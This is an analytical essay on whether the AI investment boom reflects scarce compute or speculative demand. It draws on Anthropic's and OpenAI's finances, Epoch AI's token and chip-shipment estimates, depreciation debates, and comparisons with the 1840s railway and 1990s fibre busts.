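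Only about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It has since raised $81 billion by going public. The danger comes later, once suppliers deliver the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will then cost an average of $103 billion a year. If compute still took 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $178 billion of revenue a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

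Anthropic's revenue grew 146% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* treats the reason for this slowdown as the biggest open question about the company's finances, because demand may be nearing saturation. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing capacity is evidence against saturation, but it isn't conclusive because the company doesn't disclose how it decides to divide compute between customers and research. It is also unclear how much revenue comes from other developers who buy Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice Anthropic is trying to limit.

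### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's revenue gives more reason for doubt. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said that the company ended that month close to $50 billion. In October OpenAI disclosed a projected revenue gap of around $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

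People familiar with the matter blamed the stall largely on GPT-6.2, which customers liked less than its predecessor, GPT-6. If they are right, the problem may be limited to OpenAI. Customers who dislike one lab's model can buy from another, so two flat months at OpenAI don't show that total spending on AI has stopped growing.

OpenAI's contracts look more precarious. It has committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Its reported accounts for 2025 showed costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which gives it time. But it has cut back its latest funding round and lowered its target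 valuation.

Oracle's shares fell 9.4% on 4 December, after the report, to less than $100. About half of its backlog depends on OpenAI.

### Token demand and the capacity to meet it

Revenue doesn't measure how much AI people would use if there were more chips. To address this, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips can produce. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one. Models read input tokens and write output tokens.

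The study imagines one large open model, Kimi K2.6, running on every GB200 and GB300 accelerator that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. There were about 3.4 million of these, in racks of 72, with roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. The calculation for a GB200 rack goes like this:

1. Take a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and suppose that a rack serves *B* users at once.
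2. Reading the inputs and writing the answers takes about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, or 1.5*B* in all.
3. The rack also has to move data. To write each output token it reads the whole model from memory, which takes about 869 milliseconds over 1,000 tokens however many users share the rack. Each user's stored context adds 0.5 milliseconds.
4. Arithmetic and data movement can overlap, so the batch takes whichever is longer: 1.5*B* or 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds.

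Memory reads and arithmetic take equal time at about 869 users. A rack serving fewer users spends much of its time waiting for memory. Beyond that number, arithmetic limits each rack to about 670,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI then allowed for a technique that drafts several tokens at a time and fitted the model to 111 real tests, in which hardware ran well below its theoretical speed. These adjustments gave 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. Across all the racks, capacity is 20 billion tokens a second for these short requests but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 input tokens, which are closer to what long coding tasks need.

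The study estimates demand from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Proxies for demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

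At those rates, demand would eventually exceed supply, but the date is very uncertain. The ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year. With short requests, demand would catch up in about eighteen months under the high estimate of demand and in more than four years under the low one. With long requests and the high estimate, demand was already eight times capacity. The study may also underestimate supply, because it leaves out 60% of the world's compute, or overestimate it, because it assumes that none of the chips it counts are used for research.

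The high estimate of demand also implies spending that many employers would refuse. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, the total would be about $1 trillion a year, roughly nine times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Newer data point to slower growth. Google's developer services processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, a little over four times as many as a year earlier. This measure leaves out Google's search summaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the tenfold figure, but it may be a better guide to what paying customers want. If demand grew fourfold a year, it would take about ten years, instead of eighteen months, to close a fivefold gap with supply.

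Rationing is more direct evidence of a shortage. Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. In January Microsoft was giving scarce chips first to its own products, then to its researchers, and then to Azure's customers. Those limits show that demand exceeded supply at the prices the companies charged. A lab can also run out of capacity because it prices subscriptions too low, so the premium Anthropic paid for extra compute is better evidence than its quotas.

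### Does revenue cover the cost?

Investors including Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, renewed their warnings of an AI bubble in October, as The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) reported. The simplest argument that there is a bubble is that companies spend far more on AI than customers pay for it. The four largest spenders plan $720–740 billion of capital spending this year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of about $118 billion.

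That comparison sets several years' worth of equipment against one year's revenue, and it leaves out every other customer. A fairer test compares yearly cost with new yearly revenue. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If all of it went on AI data centres at Epoch AI's typical price, it would buy about 13 gigawatts, which would cost $114 billion a year to own and run. Their cloud revenue has risen by $157 billion at an annual rate, which on this rough test covers the new cost.

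The test makes the companies look better than it should in some ways, because it leaves out their other expenses and counts revenue from one-off hardware sales and from labs spending investors' money. In other ways it makes them look worse, since much of the equipment they bought this year isn't earning revenue yet and some of it is used for their own products. The result also depends on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the same 13 gigawatts would cost $174 billion a year, more than the extra revenue.

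### Suppliers who finance their customers

Circular financing, as critics call it, can make demand for computing power look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends the money on the company's servers. The cloud company reports $1 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the lab's valuation then rises, the cloud company can also book a gain on its stake in the lab.

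Amazon and Anthropic have such an arrangement. In April Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion. It has since invested another $5 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic lists the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors in a funding round that included $15 billion from hyperscalers.

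Amazon's new money could pay for at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic also received $17 billion from customers in the third quarter, more than the $10 billion it spent on compute, so it didn't need its suppliers' money to pay for that compute. OpenAI fits the critics' description better. Its 2025 revenue covered only 38% of its costs, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders.

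Cloud companies also differ in their exposure to the two labs. Jefferies estimates that the labs supplied about 6% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter, 25% of Azure's and 45% of Google Cloud Platform's. It expected their share of AWS's revenue to reach 12–18%, or $5.5–8.3 billion, in the third quarter. AWS's revenue rose by $13 billion over the year, so the labs could account for up to about two thirds of its growth despite supplying a small part of its revenue. If a lab failed, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose both the customer and the investment.

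### How long chips last

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Sceptics argue that new chips make old ones nearly worthless much sooner, perhaps in three years, so companies are understating their costs now and will have to report the rest later.

The table shows the effect for a one-gigawatt site with $30 billion of hardware and $14 billion of land, buildings and electrical equipment. It spreads the $14 billion over 20 years and leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

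| Yearly cost | Hardware lasts six years | Hardware lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $5.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Buildings and electrical equipment | $0.7bn | $0.7bn |
| Electricity | $0.6bn | $0.6bn |
| Total | $6.3bn | $11.3bn |

Halving the life of the chips raises the yearly cost by about 80%. If Alphabet kept buying servers and networking equipment at its third-quarter rate for three years, depreciation on that equipment would reach about $17 billion a quarter with a six-year life, or $33 billion with a three-year life. Its operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion.

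A chip can stay in use for six years and still lose most of its value in the first three. Accelerators become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if rents follow, the rent on an existing chip falls by about 23% a year. In its sixth year it earns 27% of what it earned in its first. That is still several times the cost of its electricity, so the owner has good reason to keep it running. But the chip will have earned 69% of its six years' rent in the first three, when a company spreading the cost evenly over six years will have recorded only half of it. On these assumptions, companies recognise the cost too slowly, as sceptics argue, although the chips stay useful for longer than sceptics claim.

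Microsoft responds that customers have already contracted for most of its GPUs for their entire useful life. These contracts protect Microsoft from falling GPU rental prices as long as the customers keep paying. Since OpenAI is the largest of those customers, Microsoft has exchanged some of the risk that its chips will lose value for the risk that OpenAI will run out of money.

### What business users gain

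In August 2025 a paper from MIT's Project NANDA reported that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had brought no financial gain. In *Let it Ride or Abandon Ship?*, Dotan, Renbarger and Weber (2025) objected that the MIT paper attributed this to poor integration with the companies' work rather than the quality of the models. Companies can fix poor integration, although the pilots still failed. The finding is also more than a year old, and customers have spent much more since.

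By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies don't usually increase their spending that much on a tool they find useless, but they may do so for a while if they are still trying it out or fear their competitors will use it better. The spending is therefore stronger evidence that customers expect gains than that they have already made them.

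### AI answers and search advertising

AI could weaken Google's search business, which helps pay for Alphabet's data centres. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first, even though the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. One cause was AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads* quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, as saying that growth in AI Mode had an effect because of its "lower monetization".

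Schindler named currency movements as the largest cause and also mentioned a trade rule and the end of the football World Cup. *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, in Search Engine Journal, points out that AI Mode is the only cause on his list that grows as Google succeeds. Its author runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. Currency seems too small to explain most of the slowdown, because it added about one percentage point to Alphabet's total growth in the second quarter and nothing in the third, while search growth fell by five points.

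Google replies that people would not otherwise have made most AI Mode searches, and that it has only begun to put advertisements in them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. An additional search adds revenue even if it earns little, although it also uses compute. Google doesn't publish separate figures for AI Mode, so outsiders can't check how many other searches it replaces.

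Even so, the loss is small beside the growth of Google's cloud business. If AI Mode caused the whole five-point slowdown, it cost Google about $2.8 billion of revenue in the quarter, while Google Cloud's operating profit rose by $7.5 billion over the year. The loss could still grow if people move to AI answers faster than advertisers do. TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* reports a study of almost 1,900 websites, which found that shops earned about $0.89 from each visitor who came through a ChatGPT advertisement and $2.45 from each who came through a Google one. Visitors from ChatGPT may be less ready to buy.

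### Telling scarce supply from speculative demand

A large backlog is consistent with a shortage and with a bubble, because customers sign long contracts both when they need chips and when they only expect to. Prices and behaviour distinguish the two better:

| What to watch | Scarce supply | Speculative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for older accelerators | Falls by less than about 23% a year, or rises | Falls faster than new chips improve |
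| Price of short-term capacity | Higher than under long contracts | Lower, as owners try to fill empty racks |
| A lab's revenue after new chips arrive | Rises soon afterwards | Stays flat while the compute bill grows |
| Capacity that a customer gives up | Another customer rents it at a similar price | It stands idle or rents for much less |

Anthropic's third quarter fits the middle column, since the company paid extra for short-term capacity and its revenue still grew by almost half. The next large deliveries it receives will be a harder test, because it will have to find customers for capacity that it ordered more than a year earlier.

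OpenAI may soon provide evidence for the last row. If its revenue stays flat, it will probably have to delay or give up some of the compute it has reserved. Cloud providers could offer that capacity to Anthropic, which was recently short of compute. Anthropic could easily absorb a small cutback. But OpenAI's estimated share of the backlogs is more than twice Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have to more than triple its own orders to take over all of it.

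## What happened after earlier investment booms

If companies have built more data centres than customers will pay for, investors will lose money. Those losses would not necessarily slow AI itself, because most of the value of a new technology goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001 (reported in Harford 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*).

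The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares AI with earlier booms in canals (1830s), British railways (1840s), electrification (1920s) and dot-com companies (1990s). In each, a real breakthrough attracted more money than commercial returns could justify. Investment then fell, and a recession followed. The records for railways, and to a lesser extent for telecoms fibre, also show what happened to the technology.

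### British railways in the 1840s

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell their land. Parliament approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 4,538 in 1846 and 8 in 1850. Private investors, most of them individuals, paid for nearly all the construction. The data in the table come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
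|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0m | 1.0% | 2,148 | £5.0m | £2,328 |
| 1847 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4m | £2,129 |
| 1850 | £13.1m | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7m | £1,918 |
| 1856 | £9.0m | 1.2% | 8,707 | £22.0m | £2,527 |
| 1860 | £10.9m | 1.4% | 10,433 | £26.4m | £2,530 |

Railway investment fell 70% in the three years after 1847, and in 1860 it was still only a quarter of its peak. Yet the network grew by 68% in those three years. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but they had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return made more sense than abandoning them and getting nothing.

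The network's growth did eventually slow, from 35% in 1848 to 13% in 1849 and 4% in 1851, and was then about 5% a year for the rest of the decade. So the slowdown in building slowed the network's growth within about two years.

People and businesses kept using the railways more. Revenue rose by half between 1847 and 1850, even though consumer prices fell by more than a quarter, and then doubled in the 1850s. But new lines opened faster than traffic grew, so revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848. It didn't pass its 1845 level until 1856, which is a rough measure of how long traffic took to catch up with the new lines.

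Mileage also overstates the value of the railways that were built. The financial historian William Quinn told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble, instead of planning them centrally, left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems.

### Telecoms fibre from 1996

After a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, carriers raced to lay optical fibre. The economist Shane Greenstein told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that several firms had made large investments "in an uncoordinated way", each expecting huge demand. In slides on the telecoms crash, Odlyzko reports that the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. He lists the belief that internet traffic doubled every three months, or grew sixteenfold a year, among the boom's most destructive myths.

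Odlyzko (2010) put the cost of the American long-distance networks at about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP at the time. The wider technology boom was larger. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that American investment in information technology rose twice as much in the 1990s, relative to GDP, as AI investment had risen by mid-2025. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because AI capital spending has kept growing quickly.

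American investment in technology equipment and software fell 18.6% in the two years after the crash of 2000, according to official figures in Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*. This total covers much more than telecoms, and spending on fibre probably fell more steeply. Forecasters at the time disagreed about how long the slump would last. Fay's *After the fall* expected demand for new fibre to stay below its 2000 level until 2004, then grow far more slowly than in the 1990s. The consultancy TeleChoice argued that carriers could use up all the fibre in the ground by 2003 or 2004, according to eWeek's *Study*.

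Most of the fibre was idle at first. In June 2001 only 5% was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The investment bank Merrill Lynch produced another widely quoted figure, that 3% of network capacity was in use. Its analysts defended the number in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* but rejected many of the conclusions people drew from it. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that the figure was an average across new carriers with little traffic and older ones that were close to full on some routes. Many customers also couldn't use the spare long-distance capacity because fast local connections to homes and offices were in short supply.

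The crash was much worse for the companies that supplied the networks than for the people who used them. Bankruptcies and layoffs spread through the industry in 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. But total revenue from telecoms services kept rising, and wireless was booming. Even Global Crossing, a fibre company that went bankrupt, had growing data revenue.

An industry expert told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that buyers would soon be able to get whole networks for "pennies on the investment dollar". A buyer at that price can charge customers less because it doesn't have to recover the network's original cost. Some of the fibre went unused for years, and companies eventually began laying new cable while old cable was still idle, according to Communications of the ACM. Other cables from the dot-com years still carry traffic.

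### How typical these busts were

Some technology busts have been much milder. American technology investment fell by only 5% after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969, according to Gulf Times. In Britain's earlier railway mania, investment peaked at £11.0 million in 1839, or 2% of GDP, and fell 56% by 1843. But by 1845 it was above its old peak, and investors who had kept their shares had done well. Odlyzko argues that this success misled investors in the larger mania that followed.

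Investment has fallen by between 5% and 70% after earlier booms. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, gives some idea of how far AI investment might fall. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. Cutting investment to that efficient level would reduce it by a third. In a version where demand responds less to price, companies invest three times the efficient level, and the cut would be two thirds, nearly as large as the railway bust. An actual bust could stop short of the efficient level or go well past it. The model also predicts that larger booms end in deeper busts.

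The damage a bust does to the rest of the economy depends partly on who lent the money. Quinn takes comfort from the 1840s, when banks mostly stayed out and the crash had limited effects. But after the British railway bust of the 1860s, banks had large losses and cut lending. American railways had also borrowed heavily before the panic of 1873, and their failures brought down one of New York's biggest banks, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025). AI companies first built mostly with their own cash but now borrow hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a bust today would hurt lenders more than one in 2024 would have.

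A recession would also reduce the cash hyperscalers have for building. Aldasoro and colleagues compared six earlier booms, including ones in mining and property, and found that GDP growth averaged more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. The largest drop came after the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP.

These cases show that a technology can keep spreading while its investors lose heavily, but they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to do the same. People tend to compare AI with railways and the internet, which succeeded, rather than with canals, which railways made redundant. Nor can anyone observe how fast the railways would have grown without a crash. Historians also disagree about whether the railway boom of the 1840s was a bubble. Gareth Campbell of Queen's University Belfast compared railway shares with other shares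 and concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in railway shares. Odlyzko himself told Harford that he was unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

### Cheap computing power after a bust

The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital has argued that a collapse in the price of GPU computing would hurt investors but help start-ups and long-term innovation. Data-centre owners would keep their sites running as long as rent covered electricity, staff and repairs. Even if staff and repairs cost twice as much as electricity, all three together would come to only about $1.8 billion of the $8.5 billion a year that a typical one-gigawatt site costs. Rents could therefore drop by almost 80% before owners began to switch machines off.

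Owners who couldn't repay their debts might have to sell their AI hardware. *The AI investment race* predicts steep losses in these sales because the hardware has few other uses. The buyers could then rent out the chips very cheaply, just as buyers of bankrupt fibre networks could undercut the carriers that had built them.

The savings would be uneven. A lab with long contracts, such as Anthropic, would keep paying the old prices until it renegotiated or went bankrupt. Google and Meta already own most of the computing power they use, so lower rents wouldn't reduce what they had paid for it. Start-ups, universities and labs that had signed few contracts before the crash would benefit most.

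They would also have to act quickly. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that Britain still uses Victorian track and tunnels, while more than half of AI capex goes on servers and chips that become obsolete in a few years. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a chip left idle for three years will lose more than half its rental value, whereas fibre could sit unused for much longer and still find customers.

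Laid fibre, however, was not ready to use until it was lit, which means installing the equipment that sends data through it. In a stock-market filing, the carrier Qwest said that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Owners of unlit fibre had therefore spent only a third to a half of what they needed for a working network. The closest equivalent in AI is a data centre with power but no chips, since the building and electrical equipment make up about a third of a site's cost. After a bust, those buildings could sit empty for years and still save a later builder time and money.

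Unlike unused fibre, an installed accelerator can start work for a new customer almost at once. An AI crash would therefore leave developers with more capacity ready to use than the fibre bust left internet companies, though that capacity would last for a shorter time.

### AI's need for new investment

A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Much of AI's progress comes from rapid growth in computing power and from better algorithms, which both depend on rapid growth in money and staff. Both could slow if investors stop increasing their funding each year. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a lack of money was hardly limiting its phones.

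Earlier busts suggest roughly how an AI investment bust would affect computing power. The calculation below uses the earlier example's growth trend and yearly gain in compute per dollar, and again ignores retired chips, but it follows the stock of computing power for two years.

| Yearly spending over the next two years | World's stock of compute after two years |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 6.3 times today's |
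| Stays flat | 2.8 times |
| Falls 19%, like American technology investment after 2000 | 2.5 times |
| Falls 44%, like railway investment from 1847 to 1849 | 2.2 times |

Most of the loss comes from spending no longer growing. Holding spending flat instead of following the trend cuts the final stock by more than half, while a fall as steep as the railways' cuts it by only about another fifth. This supports the reader's argument, because AI could suffer a severe compute slowdown without a crash in spending. The railways needed far less new money once companies had built the main lines, and their revenue doubled in a decade when investment was mostly below a quarter of its peak.

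The result depends on chips improving at the same rate during a bust. Chip designers might cut their research, but they might also cut their prices, so each dollar would buy more. Frontier labs' computing capacity could also grow faster than the total for a while if they rented what other customers gave up.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but said that share prices can crash without investment falling much, particularly if hyperscalers have steady income from other businesses. He added that this seemed more plausible when capex was smaller relative to revenue and relied less on debt. He also argued that past investment has already determined much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more money. The reader found this partly convincing, and came to think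 it less likely that lower investment and slower progress would keep reinforcing each other.

Evidence from the railways supports Todd's view of the delay, since the network grew fastest in the year after spending peaked. But AI companies may be able to stop sooner. A company that has built half a railway has to finish it to earn anything, whereas the owner of an empty data centre has yet to pay most of the cost and can wait for chips to get cheaper. Contracts limit that freedom, but less than their size suggests. Most of Anthropic's commitments fall due more than a year from now, so the company would have time to renegotiate them.

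## Chip shipments and market shares

How much a downturn would slow AI depends partly on how fast companies are adding compute now. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold.

The surge in 2023 started from a low base and came mostly from the H100. According to Epoch AI's quarterly tables, Nvidia and Google sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. H100 sales rose thirteenfold over that period and made up 79% of the later total.

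Growth in the world's stock of compute has slowed more gently than growth in additions. The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the latest one-year period reported by Epoch AI. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. Compute growth has therefore already slowed slightly, during a spending boom.

### How revenue becomes a chip count

Most designers don't regularly publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps for Nvidia:

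1. Take the revenue Nvidia reports from data-centre computing products and remove a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors about sales of each one.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get a number of chips.
4. Convert that number into H100-equivalents.

Estimating TPU shipments takes more guesswork, because Google buys the chips from Broadcom and neither company publishes how many. Broadcom says custom accelerators bring in 65–70% of its AI chip revenue. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the 2025 amount to Google, or roughly $12 billion. It then estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of about 60%. At that margin, a TPU that costs Broadcom $4,800 to make would cost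 Google $12,000.

The answer depends heavily on which chip model Google bought. The table shows how much compute $12 billion would buy at Epoch AI's estimated prices, and includes chips from two other designers for comparison.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
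| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | 0.5 million |

In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this and a few smaller changes raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, but raised the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

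Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's chips needed an even larger correction. Epoch AI had inferred from two data centres that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s, less than 4% of the world total at the end of 2025. The Nvidia estimates matter much more and have proved more accurate. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

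Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. Growth rates should be more reliable than totals, since a price estimate that is always 15% too high doesn't change them. Mistakes about when buyers switched to a new chip model still affect them. The database also leaves out some chips, including those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. If buyers move towards chips that Epoch AI doesn't count, its figures will show a slowdown that has not happened.

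### Between chip generations

Epoch AI saw some signs that growth in additions had slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant. There are only about ten quarterly figures, and they vary enough that a steady trend could have produced the same pattern. A real slowdown could also be undetectable so far, because if annual growth fell from 2.5-fold to twofold, sales a year later would be only 20% below the trend.

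Buyers may also have been between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. Compute per dollar rises in jumps as new generations arrive. Epoch AI finds that compute per dollar spent on chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, more than the 30% it reported in May for accelerators. Compute per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

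These jumps are large enough to hide the underlying trend. If compute additions grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more compute every year, chip spending must be growing by about 68% a year. With the same growth in spending, additions would grow 1.7-fold in a year without a new chip generation and 3.4-fold in a year when compute per dollar doubled. A few slow quarters before Rubin are therefore weak evidence that demand is fading.

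Nvidia's next results fit this explanation. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 2.1 times its level a year earlier. With that revenue growth, staying on the 2.5-fold trend required only 19% more compute per dollar than the year before. The first half of 2027 will provide a better test, because Rubin should make up much more of Nvidia's sales. If additions are still only doubling each year by then, the slowdown is probably real.

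### Market shares

In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold nearly two thirds of the compute that came from the five largest designers, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832,000 | 64% |
| Google | 183,000 | 14% |
| AMD | 169,000 | 13% |
| Amazon | about 80,000 | 6% |
| Huawei | 45,000 | 3% |

(The Amazon figure is a rough one that spreads Epoch AI's corrected total for 2024 evenly over the year.)

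In January 2026 Nvidia still accounted for more than 60% of the world's total. Google has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The average chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so the shipments' combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

If total sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since the third quarter of 2024, they reached about 8.2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Google's share would then be about 25%, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Nvidia probably still sells more than half of the total.

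Broadcom's accounts roughly support the TPU estimate. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If custom accelerators still make up 65–70% of that revenue, they brought in about $11 billion. Google's 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion at $12,000 each, leaving a plausible amount for other customers.

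One of them is OpenAI, whose first chip, Jalapeno, has started to ship. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims that it runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He is selling the chip, so the claim needs independent tests. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue next quarter, and Tan has said its AI business could double in 2027. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic alone has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027.

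Forecasters have struggled to predict how fast shipments of custom chips would grow. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) predicted that the ten largest buyers' shipments of servers with these chips would triple between 2024 and 2027. By mid-2026, Broadcom's shipments of custom accelerators had more than tripled in one year.

Amazon's chips have fewer outside users. Anthropic has been by far the largest, and OpenAI has since agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Huawei's share is especially uncertain because estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

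### Nvidia's results and commitments

Growth in custom chips has not reduced Nvidia's sales. In the quarter to October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. Its gross margin was 74.8%, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, slightly more than the combined cash shortfall of the four largest spenders in the third quarter.

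Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, 71% more than a year earlier. Sales to everyone else, including neoclouds and industrial companies, almost tripled to $47.5 billion. The hyperscalers' share therefore fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. Some of the newer buyers borrow heavily to pay for their chips, so Nvidia's sales now depend more on credit.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January, 12% more than in the previous quarter. The January quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

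By the end of October, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Tom's Hardware reports that multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. About $203 billion of the $390 billion falls in the 2028 financial year, which roughly matches calendar 2027. At the gross margin of 72–73% that Nvidia expects for that year, parts worth $203 billion would support sales of about $740 billion, 60% above the latest quarter's annualised sales. This assumes that Nvidia sells everything it buys in the same year and has no other production costs.

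Nvidia forecasts 75% revenue growth for that year. If a dollar buys 30–49% more compute than the year before, the compute Nvidia sells would grow by a factor of 2.3–2.6, close to the recent trend. But Nvidia plans to set new prices to recover its higher costs, which could reduce the gain in compute per dollar.

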